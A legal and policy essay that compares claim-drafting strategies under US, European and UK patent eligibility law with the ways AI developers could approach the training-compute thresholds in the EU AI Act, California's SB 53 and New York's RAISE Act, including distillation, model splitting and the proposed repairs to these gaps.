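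Kesan and Wang's data allow a rough check on filings. Between the period before *Alice* and the period from the decision to the end of 2016, monthly applications fell by 8.6% in business methods, 9.9% in software and 10.2% in bioinformatics. Applications of all kinds fell by 10.6%, so there was no general move away from the affected fields. Kesan and Wang also report much steeper declines, including 79% in e-commerce, but they warn that delays in examination may have reduced the later counts. The totals also do not show whether applicants replaced weak applications with stronger ones. In an earlier count, Colleen Chien and Jiun Ying Wu found that applicants in these fields who received a subject-matter rejection abandoned their applications more often after *Alice* than before it.

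The effect of guidance is easier to isolate. IPWatchdog's *A Look at the Data* (2020), which summarises a report by the Patent Office's economists, says that the likelihood of a subject-matter rejection in a first office action rose by 31% across 33 affected technology areas in the 18 months after *Alice*. In January 2019 the Office issued new guidance that sorted abstract ideas into three groups: mathematical concepts, certain methods of organising human activity, and mental processes. Examiners needed a director's approval to treat anything else as abstract. A claim that recited an abstract idea would still pass if it integrated the idea into a "practical application". USPTO's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) reports that first-action subject-matter rejections in the affected areas fell by 25% over the following year.

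Neither the statute nor the Supreme Court's test had changed. Changes in drafting cannot explain the whole fall in rejections either, because rejections also became less likely for applications filed before the guidance and examined after it. Drafters could not have written those applications with the guidance in mind, although they could have amended some claims later. The economists also found that uncertainty, measured by how much the rejection rate varied, fell by 44%. Uncertainty had fallen after an earlier memorandum from 2018, but it fell similarly in technologies that *Alice* had barely affected, so the memorandum had no distinct effect.

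The best evidence that wording alone changed outcomes is still indirect, and the 2019 figures suggest that drafters were not responsible for every fall in rejections.

### New guidance for AI patents

The Office has since become more welcoming to software, especially AI. In August 2025 it sent a memorandum to examiners in the software and business-method centres, reminding them that a claim recites a mental process only if a person could practically carry out the steps in the mind. Much of machine learning therefore doesn't count as a mental process. In close cases, examiners were to reject a claim only if it was more likely than not to be ineligible.

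*Ex parte Desjardins* followed a month later. It concerned a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on successive tasks without losing its ability to perform the earlier ones. The Office's appeal board had rejected the claims as an abstract idea. A review panel led by the Office's director, John Squires, set that rejection aside, reasoning that the method improved how the model worked. The panel relied partly on the application's statements that the method saved storage and made the system less complex, and found that the claims reflected this improvement. It left a separate rejection for obviousness in place. The Office made the decision binding on its examiners and board, then added it to the examiners' manual.

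Under *Desjardins*, applicants gain an advantage by describing a technical benefit in the original application. This may simply encourage fuller disclosure, which is part of what the public receives in return for a patent. But applicants write these descriptions themselves, and examiners, who have limited time and no laboratory, can rarely check them.

The Office has also encouraged applicants to file sworn declarations explaining why an invention is eligible, known as subject matter eligibility declarations (SMEDs). *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance* (Rogitz, 2026) reports that Squires issued updated advice on them in April 2026. Law360's *USPTO Details Best Practices For Subject Matter Declarations* reports that he has recommended submitting them early and keeping them separate from other evidence. With a declaration, an applicant can change how the examiner sees a claim without rewording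 it. Unlike an attorney's argument, though, a declaration is evidence, and whoever signs it risks penalties for a false statement.

### Passing the Office and failing in court

None of this guidance binds a court. The Office has no power to make substantive rules about what is patentable, and the Federal Circuit said in *In re Rudy* (2020) that the guidance is not itself the law. A judge can therefore find a claim ineligible under *Alice* even if an examiner correctly allowed it under the guidance.

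The two proceedings also differ in who takes part. An examiner normally hears only from the applicant. A competitor often studies the claim closely only when the owner sues, perhaps years later and with a lot of money at stake. The law presumes a granted patent is valid, but eligibility is largely a legal question, and a judge can sometimes decide it from the patent and the pleadings before the parties gather evidence. Courts rarely get to correct generous examiners before a lawsuit, because an applicant who gets a patent has no reason to appeal.

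ChargePoint held patents on charging stations that drivers and operators could control over a network. In 2019 the Federal Circuit ruled that the claims ChargePoint had asserted against a competitor were ineligible because they were directed to the abstract idea of communicating over a network. A year later the Patent Office, which had also granted ChargePoint's patents, issued the patent that IPWatchdog's author used for his test. He attributes the different outcomes to the technical detail in the newer patent, though no court had tested that patent when he wrote.

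For AI, the main ruling is *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025). Recentive held patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations should show in which regions. The Federal Circuit found them ineligible because they applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data without improving the learning method. Training a model repeatedly and updating it with new data did not make the patents eligible, since machine learning ordinarily works that way. The ruling is compatible with *Desjardins*, because DeepMind claimed a change to the training method itself. An attorney can learn from the two decisions to describe an invention as an improvement to the learning method, but not how much real improvement must support that description if a competitor challenges the patent.

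Rulings from 2026 show that courts can still find granted patents ineligible. In July, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (CAFC) partly reversed a decision against four patents on digital picture frames and revived a suit against Amazon (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*). In September, it found claims for calculating profitability ineligible, although a patent examiner had allowed them and a trial judge had upheld them (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*).

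Later that month the Federal Circuit upheld a win on the pleadings for Google and YouTube (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Section 101 Dismissal for Google Over Internet Advertising Patents*). In October the streaming company Hulu also prevailed over the owner of advertising patents (McDermott, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Win for Hulu Due to Ineligibility of Digital Ad Tech*). These four cases show that the Office's friendlier approach has not carried over to the courts, but they cannot establish a failure rate, particularly since owners and competitors litigate only a small and unusual fraction of patents.

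The Supreme Court has shown little interest in settling the matter. On 16 November 2026 it declined to hear two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's eligibility rulings (Brachmann 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*). Congress could change the test. The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act in July 2026, which prompted Osenga's *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* (2026). Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs* reports that several senators strongly supported the bill at a hearing, while others worried about healthcare costs.

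The version introduced in 2025 would replace the judge-made exceptions with a list of exclusions. One covers processes that are substantially economic, financial or business, unless nobody could practically perform them without a machine. Naming a computer in a step would not be enough to avoid the exclusion. The courier company would therefore have a reason to claim its method only for depots that sort 100,000 parcels an hour, which no clerk could do by hand.

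## How European patent law treats claims reworded to include hardware

Unlike the American bill, European patent law lets a business method escape exclusion if the claim names a computer. Naming a computer isn't enough to get a patent, however, because examiners ignore the business part of the claim when they judge whether the invention is obvious. The European Patent Office (EPO) works under the European Patent Convention, a treaty separate from EU law. Its boards of appeal settled on this approach in the early 2000s, after briefly treating methods and machines differently.

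### Programs and business methods "as such"

Article 52 of the European Patent Convention permits patents for inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial application. An invention involves an inventive step if it would not have been obvious to a skilled person who knew everything already public. The article also lists things that are not inventions, including mathematical methods, business methods and computer programs, but it excludes them only "as such". The European Patent Office's boards of appeal interpret the list to mean that an invention must have "technical character".

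The words "as such" allow two readings. The Enlarged Board of Appeal, the EPO's highest tribunal, illustrated both in its opinion G 3/08 with the example of a cup bearing a company logo (European Patent Office, 2011). On the older reading, called the "contribution approach", an examiner first subtracts what is already known. Cups are already known, so the applicant has contributed only a logo, and the examiner can refuse the claim as an aesthetic creation. On the later reading, the examiner ignores what is known and considers only what kind of thing the claim covers. The claim then avoids the exclusion because a cup is not on the list of exclusions, with or without a logo.

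The contribution approach is harder to avoid through drafting. But it brings novelty into a test that is supposed to come before novelty, which was Justice Stewart's objection in *Flook*. The boards abandoned the approach in the late 1990s, and applicants could then look for hardware to add to their claims.

### One pension scheme, two claims

The European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.5.1 dated 8 September 2000* (2001), usually called *Pension Benefit* (T 931/95), concerned a way of running company pensions. A computer received the number, ages and earnings of each employer's staff and calculated their average age, the cost of insuring their lives and the administrative expenses. It used these to calculate the employer's contribution to a common trust, the life insurance to buy for each employee, and the benefits each would receive. The US Patent Office had already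 granted a patent on the system, and the applicant cited *State Street* in its favour.

The applicant claimed the scheme as a method that used "data processing means" and "average age computing means". The board held that this was a method of doing business as such. It reasoned that every step had an economic purpose and that accepting a claim merely because it contained technical features would be "too formalistic".

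The applicant had also claimed an apparatus that performed the same calculations, and this claim passed Article 52. The board reasoned that the article excludes "schemes, rules and methods" for doing business but does not mention apparatus, and that a programmed computer is a physical thing made for a useful purpose. It conceded that "apparatus" and "means" could describe an organisation and its departments, but accepted the applicant's explanation that they meant a computer.

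Rewording the scheme as a machine therefore changed the result under Article 52, but the board still refused the apparatus claim for lack of an inventive step. Any improvement lay in the economics of the pension scheme. The board imagined a programmer who already knew the scheme and only needed to put it on a computer, which was by then ordinary business practice.

### Hardware passes, but business rules earn no credit

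The same board stopped treating methods differently from machines in the European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.5.1 dated 21 April 2004* (2004), known as *Hitachi* (T 258/03). Hitachi had applied to patent an online Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. A bidder with a slow connection can lose because the acceptance arrives late. Hitachi avoided this by having bidders submit two figures in advance, a desired price and a maximum for breaking ties, so nobody had to respond live. Suppose Ana and Ben both enter a desired price of €100, with maximums of €130 and €120. The server lowers the price to €100, finds two bidders, and raises it until it passes €120 and Ben drops out.

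The board held that the apparatus claim had technical character because it named a server, client computers and a network. It then applied the same reasoning to the method claim, departing from *Pension Benefit*. An examiner could disregard a computer as commonplace only by comparing it with what is already known, which would bring back the contribution approach. The board accepted that, by its reasoning, even writing with pen and paper has technical character.

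The board had decided how to judge the inventive step of such a mixture two years earlier, in the European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.5.1 dated 26 September 2002* (2003), known as *COMVIK* (T 641/00). The patent covered a mobile phone's SIM card with two identities, so that a user could charge business calls to one account and private calls to another. The board held that only features contributing to an invention's technical character can support an inventive step. Dividing the cost of calls was a financial and administrative idea, so it could not support one.

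An examiner following *COMVIK* deletes such features and makes the business aim part of the task set for an imaginary engineer. In that case, the engineer had to adapt the phone network so that users could separate different kinds of call. Engineers already knew of cards that could hold several applications, and the network already charged each call to the identity that made it. Giving one card two identities was therefore the obvious answer, and the patent's owner lost.

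Hitachi's claim to an auction method failed in the same way. Sending and storing bids was technical but well known, while the rules for finding the winner concerned only prices. Hitachi argued that those rules solved a technical problem, the delay in the network. The board replied that the rules avoided the delay by changing the auction, whereas an earlier system had used a technical solution, synchronising the bidders' clocks. An auctioneer could run Hitachi's auction with written bids instead of a computer and get the same winner.

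The board accepted that one step might be technical, but considered it routine programming. Hitachi's server found the highest maximum by raising the price in increments, which suits a computer, whereas a human auctioneer would look at the bids. In one alternative version of its claims, Hitachi recast the conditions of the auction as "rules" that the system "fired". The board held that the new wording made no difference.

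### The parcel method under both tests

Suppose the courier company's attorney first claims the parcel method without any equipment. The EPO would refuse the claim under Article 52 because it covers a business method as such. If the attorney added the words "in a computer", Article 52 would no longer exclude the claim.

The examiner then considers what each feature contributes. Storing deadlines in a computer is technical, but any computer can store data. Ranking parcels by their latest departure time, which is the deadline minus travel time, is a business decision, so the examiner includes it in the programmer's instructions. A programmer given those instructions would find it obvious to write the program, so the claim fails for lack of an inventive step.

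The claim to ranking parcels by urgency would fail even if the ranking were new to the delivery business, because a business rule does not count towards inventive step, however ingenious it is. Rewording the claim to cover a dispatch system or a storage medium would not help. Adding a conveyor belt would not help either, because conveyor belts are well known and loading urgent parcels first does not make them work better.

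The courier might succeed if its ranking affected the machinery. The European Patent Office's *Press Communiqué of 10 March 2021 on decision G 1/19* (2021) gives the example of a program that controls a machine to prolong its life. If the courier found that loading parcels in a certain order of weight reduced wear on the belt's motor, that order could count towards an inventive step. The claim would then protect a way of reducing motor wear, and rivals could still rank parcels by urgency.

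### What the Enlarged Board confirmed

In the referral that led to G 3/08, the EPO's president, Alison Brimelow, warned that overcoming the exclusion of programs could become "a formality". The Enlarged Board declined to answer in 2010 because the president may refer a question only if the boards have given conflicting decisions, and it found no such conflict. It nevertheless explained that, under existing case law, an applicant can avoid exclusion merely by mentioning a computer or a storage medium, but a claim that adds no more than this to an excluded program "will always still fail" for lack of an inventive step. The Enlarged Board acknowledged that many people found this distasteful. It called the system practicable and noted that about seventy decisions had cited *COMVIK*, but said it was not its task to judge whether the system was correct.

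Cockbain and Sterckx (2011), in *A sun-tanned or 3D smurf?*, argue that the opinion replaced the correct reading of "as such" with one that has no basis in the treaty's legislative history. If they are right, the boards have greatly weakened the exclusion at the stage where the treaty placed it. The practical loss is smaller, because business rules still don't count in the applicant's favour when examiners later assess obviousness. But examiners must now argue about obviousness in cases where they could once have refused a business method outright.

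The Enlarged Board endorsed *COMVIK* more firmly in G 1/19, decided in March 2021. Bentley Systems had applied to patent a computer simulation of a crowd moving through a building. The simulation's only input and output were numbers. The Enlarged Board held that *COMVIK* applies to simulations as it does to other software. A simulation can contribute to an inventive step if it has a technical effect beyond running on a computer, but it need not directly affect the physical world.

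Two of the Enlarged Board's answers in the European Patent Office's *G 0001/19 (Pedestrian simulation) of 10.03.2021* (2021) limit what an applicant can gain by drafting. Basing a simulation on technical principles, such as the physics of the thing simulated, is not enough. Claiming the simulation as part of a design process, for example to verify the design of a building, does not change the answer. According to the European Patent Office's *Two-hurdle approach G 1/19*, the Enlarged Board also observed that eligibility may have become easier to establish over the years and inventive step harder.

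### The United Kingdom gives up its own test

British courts apply the same treaty provisions through the Patents Act 1977, but for twenty years they read them differently. In *Aerotel* (2006), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales set out four steps:

1. Interpret the claim.
2. Identify what the inventor has actually contributed.
3. Decide whether that contribution consists solely of excluded matter.
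4. Check whether the contribution is technical.

The *Aerotel* test was close to the old contribution approach. The parcel method would have failed at the third step, because the company had contributed only a way of organising deliveries. Within weeks, an EPO board rejected the test as inconsistent with the European Patent Convention, but British courts and examiners kept using it.

That ended with the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The company had applied to patent a system that recommends music or other files likely to produce an emotional response similar to that produced by a file the user already likes. The system used an artificial neural network, a model that learns a task by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs are close to target outputs. A hearing officer refused the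 application, the High Court allowed it, and the Court of Appeal refused it again. All three applied *Aerotel*.

The company argued that "computer" meant only a conventional digital computer, which would have helped keep the neural network outside the exclusion for programs. The Supreme Court disagreed. A program is a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow, and a neural network is such a set. In its guidance on the judgment, *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), the UK Intellectual Property Office adds that building the weights permanently into a chip makes no difference, so an applicant cannot escape the definition by moving a network from software into hardware.

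The court then abandoned *Aerotel* in favour of the EPO's "any hardware" approach, and held that the claims still passed because they included a database, a communications network and a user's device. The case went back to the UKIPO, whose examiners must now identify the features that contribute to the invention's technical character before they consider inventive step. They keep the British method of assessing obviousness, but may count only those features towards inventive step. In May 2026 an examiner concluded that the recommendation system lacked an inventive step, and the patent attorneys GJE expected a second refusal in *Emotional Perception*.

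The change of test may alter few results. Mathys & Squire's *After Emotional Perception* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court expected little change in what was patentable, and that nobody had shown it a case where the two tests gave different results. Under both tests, the result depends mostly on what officials regard as technical.

### An undefined word

The applicant in *Pension Benefit* objected that "technical" had no clear meaning. The board more or less agreed, but replied that "invention" was not clear either, that nobody had offered a better term, and that later decisions could clarify what "technical" meant. A quarter of a century later, Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules* still lists what counts as technical character among the questions British courts may have to settle.

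An undefined term gives drafters room to choose how they describe an invention. Mathys & Squire describes how the UKIPO accepted most of a group of applications by Landmark Graphics for modelling underground rock, then refused a later one for a geological model that ranged from planetary to pore scale. Mathys & Squire suggests that the accepted inventions solved a problem in modelling physical reality, while the refused one only represented information in a more sophisticated way. An attorney could probably describe many geological models either way. The UKIPO also accepted software that organised maintenance in an industrial plant, including finding suitably qualified staff, because it interacted with the plant. Software that picked qualified staff for an office would look much more like a business method.

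Officials also disagree about which features count. In one of the first British decisions under the new approach, which concerned on-screen dial gauges for ships, the hearing officer's analysis differed markedly from the examiner's, according to Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026). Attorneys adapt quickly, and Reddie & Grose published *Drafting Strategies for UKIPO and EPO Computer-Implemented Inventions After Emotional Perception* (2026) three days after the new guidance appeared.

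Defenders of the method can answer that describing an invention as technical does not make it so. *COMVIK* requires that the claimed features solve the technical problem, and the examiner compares them with earlier documents that the applicant did not write. Hitachi lost even though it described its auction as a solution to network delay. A fixed definition would also become outdated. The Supreme Court gave that reason for refusing to limit the meaning of "computer" to today's machines, since quantum computers process information in a fundamentally different way.

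This answer works well against a business method with a computer added, where the business rule is easy to recognise and set aside. It works less well for inventions like Landmark's, because the examiner must first decide what problem the invention solves, and the applicant is usually the first to describe that problem.

### A drafting form that worked in medicine

The EPO has sometimes let applicants benefit from a change in wording. The original treaty barred patents on methods of treating people or animals. It allowed a company to patent a known substance for its first medical use, but did not clearly provide for later uses. For example, if a firm discovered that an old painkiller prevented strokes, it could not patent the drug, which was not new, or the treatment.

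Swiss practice offered a way round this. The firm would claim "the use of substance X for the manufacture of a medicament for treating disease Y", which covers making a drug and not treating a patient. In 1984, in decision G 5/83, the Enlarged Board accepted these "Swiss-type" claims. It held that the new treatment could make the claim novel even if the manufacturer made the drug exactly as before. The board reasoned that the ban on patenting treatments existed to leave doctors and vets free to do their work, and that a claim to manufacture did not interfere with that.

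Here the applicant did get a patent because of the wording. The case for allowing it was stronger than in *Hitachi*, because the inventor had discovered a real medical effect and the claim was consistent with the reason for the ban. The logic was still strained, as a later application for nicotinic acid shows. Doctors already used the drug to lower blood fats, and the applicant's new idea was that patients should take it once a day before sleep, even though a factory can make the same tablet whatever time the patient takes it.

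Before the Enlarged Board decided that case in 2010, as G 2/08, the member states had revised the treaty to let applicants claim a known substance directly "for use in" a new treatment. The revision took effect in December 2007. The Enlarged Board held that a new dosing schedule could qualify, but that the reason for tolerating Swiss-type claims no longer applied. It stopped accepting them for inventions whose only novelty was a new medical use, after a three-month transition period that began when the decision was published. The ruling did not affect patents already granted, so some Swiss-type claims will remain in force into the early 2030s.

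## Training-compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York

A developer cannot get below a compute threshold by renaming a model, because the test compares the model's total training compute with a numerical limit. But the developer calculates that total, which depends on which operations the law counts, over what period, and whether it combines the work of different companies. Unlike patent applicants, who adjusted the wording of their claims, a developer near the threshold would adjust its training plan or its compute accounting.

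### The tests in December 2026

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

The European Commission added a lower threshold in its guidelines of July 2025. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can produce language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. The figure is only an indicator. Under the guidelines, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

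California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model, using that much compute itself. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they too must report safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

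New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure and applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely, including the revenue test. Both acts impose duties only on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that rent out computing power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier-AI law.

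Federal law does not appear to have displaced any of these acts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In September 2026 Newsom was still criticising "inaction by Congress" in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In November he asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised quick legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The one federal threshold, also 10²⁶, came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026).

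### What goes into the total

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the compute, the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts it with a smaller, selected dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers may also have a model write text or other data, called "synthetic data", for later training.

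The AI Act's threshold refers to cumulative compute. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes compute used for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) concludes that fine-tuning therefore probably counts, but finds it unclear whether very small amounts do. SB 53 counts compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

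| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts (named) | Counts (named) |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts if meant to enhance capabilities | Counts (named) |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts (named) | Not named |
| Training a separate "teacher" model | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

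California's definition counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't lower its total by training in integer arithmetic. The EU definition mentions only floating-point operations. A provider that trained partly in integer arithmetic could argue that, read literally, the definition excludes those operations, even though the resulting model would be much the same.

A developer might also release a model early and finish training it afterwards, since the recital refers to activities before deployment. The Commission's guidelines largely prevent this by treating everything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Renaming the updated version does not restart the count of training compute.

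### A model close to the line

Take a model with 100 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its pre-training compute is

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 10% below the EU line. Now suppose the provider spends another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on later training, made up as follows:

- 0.2 × 10²⁴ on fine-tuning;
- 1.3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning;
- 0.5 × 10²⁴ on generating synthetic data.

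The total comes to 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the EU presumption applies. The total would still exceed the threshold if the provider left out the fine-tuning or the synthetic data, but leaving out the reinforcement learning would reduce it to 9.7 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply.

Because the recital counts activities by their intended purpose, a provider can dispute which training runs should be included. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve harder problems is clearly meant to enhance its capabilities. But the provider could relabel other runs, rather than the model as a whole, by saying that they taught the model to refuse dangerous requests or were research experiments. Some of those descriptions will be true, and a single run can serve several purposes, so an official would need the training records to judge them.

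The Commission's guidelines also give providers some leeway in measuring compute, because they accept an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. A provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations in good faith may have used 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold but within the permitted error.

The same model is far below California's threshold, as it used only 11% of 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with ten times as much compute would raise a similar problem, but calling the later training "alignment" would not help its developer, because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning regardless of their purpose.

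### A distilled student and a modified model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and the same company trains a 20-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training, because the model runs only forwards and its parameters are not updated. The teacher therefore uses about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate the data.

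In the EU the student's total is therefore about 3.2 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the threshold. Counting the 1.1 × 10²⁵ used to train the teacher would raise the total to 1.42 × 10²⁵, but the recital doesn't clearly require this. The student is still a general-purpose model with the lighter duties, because its total far exceeds 10²³.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute used to make the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments rewrote much of the act, and this clause may not have survived.

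Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the modifying company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

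This rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt existing models, but it also lets companies split training between them. Suppose one company stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases the model, and an unrelated company adds another 2 × 10²⁴. The modification is 22% of the original, so the second company does not become a provider. The first company's model never exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither has to treat the result as a systemic-risk model, although a single company doing the same training would have to. The arrangement should fail if the second company is working on the first one's behalf, because the guidelines then attribute the work to the first.

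California's definition of a frontier developer seems to leave a similar gap, because it requires the company itself to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If one company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another added 2 × 10²⁵, the total would exceed 10²⁶, but neither company would have used that much itself.

### Four ways to save training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They wrote while Biden's order was in force, so much of the American law they discuss is out of date, but their technical estimates and proposed repairs still apply to laws with compute thresholds. The techniques are mostly redesigns to the threshold, in the terms used for the earlier cases. Developers also use all four for ordinary reasons, chiefly to save money.

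A developer can fine-tune, or keep training, a model that is just under the compute threshold instead of building a bigger one. Biden's order did not specify whether the extra compute counted, and SB 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model already exceeded the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several, so that regulators don't have to track every small adaptation. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training.

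They derive the 15% from a well-known DeepMind study of how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. The error varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a fall of 2% before calling an improvement real. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, compute has to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%, which they round up. In the worked example the line would be 1.35 × 10²⁴, so the provider's 2 × 10²⁴ of later training would count. But a provider that stopped at 1.3 × 10²⁴ would use 1.03 × 10²⁵ in all and escape, whereas under the EU's present rule it would not.

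The proposal also assumes that small amounts of fine-tuning rarely change what a model can do in general, an assumption that looks weaker now. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pre-training results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that sharply improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. The EU and Californian approach of adding up all later training seems safer, even if it means more bookkeeping.

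Model reuse includes distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning, kickstarting and reincarnation, in which a new model learns partly from existing ones. In one kickstarting experiment, the new model needed about a tenth as many training steps to match one trained from scratch, and then surpassed it. Pistillo and Villalobos also imagine a developer training an "incognito" teacher model above the compute threshold and releasing only the smaller student model that learns from it.

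They suggest that a law could cover the student model whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, or could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. Either change would cover the student in the worked example.

The tenfold figure is weakly supported, though. It rests partly on students being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and smaller students are often weaker. When Pistillo and Villalobos compare language models at equal performance, the best distilled models save 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5. A rule covering students of large teachers would not need such an estimate, but it would require officials to find out about unreleased teachers, and it could cover a small, harmless student only because its teacher was large.

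An incognito teacher would help a developer less in California than in the EU. SB 53 makes a company a frontier developer when it trains a model above the compute threshold, whether or not it releases the model, while most EU duties for providers depend on placing a model on the market. Ansari cites an analysis finding that the AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that its application to them remains undeveloped.

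In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the enlarged version, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of training compute. They would lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for expanded models, or to 2 × 10²⁴ to allow for the largest savings. The EU's cumulative count probably already includes both the original training and the expansion, but it does not correct for the efficiency gained.

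The last technique is to move compute from training to inference, when a finished model answers requests. A model can generate many answers and choose the best, or reason for longer before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains then level off, except in mathematics and coding, where they continue for longer. Ansari found in a survey that the EU threshold, Biden's order and the emerging British rules all left out inference.

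The proposed fix is to convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. Suppose a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP for each unit of output. If the developer uses 10¹⁴ instead, a thousandfold increase, the proposal would multiply the training compute by a hundred. The model would then count as 10²⁶ FLOP and exceed the EU threshold.

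This would be hard to administer. Total training compute is fixed once training ends, but inference compute varies by request, and often the user or another company decides how much to use. The same model could be below the threshold for a short question and above it for a long one. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that officials might have to monitor hundreds of smaller models. They also question how attractive it is to shift compute from training to inference, because a developer reduces training compute once but needs extra inference compute for every request. This matters less to a company that uses a model on a few valuable problems of its own.

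Three of the repairs would also give developers a reason to recharacterise their techniques, for example if a law set a lower threshold for "expanded" or "distilled" models. Applying the threshold would then partly involve disputes about categories, which legislators hoped to avoid by choosing a number. The estimated savings would also go out of date, since many come from experiments on models far smaller than today's.

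### Designation below the line and rebuttal above it

The EU's more general remedy is to let the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

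Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model, including its number of parameters, training data, compute, benchmark performance, the tools it can use, and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate a distilled model, or one that two companies trained in turn, without first deciding whose compute to count.

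The Commission can designate a model whatever compute figure the provider calculates, but it has to notice the model first. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will, and those below the threshold send no such notice. The lower 10²³ indicator for general-purpose models helps, because providers of these models must document their training compute and the Commission can ask for that documentation. But the Act exempts many open-source models from this duty. Designation also takes time, and the provider does not have the extra duties until it happens.

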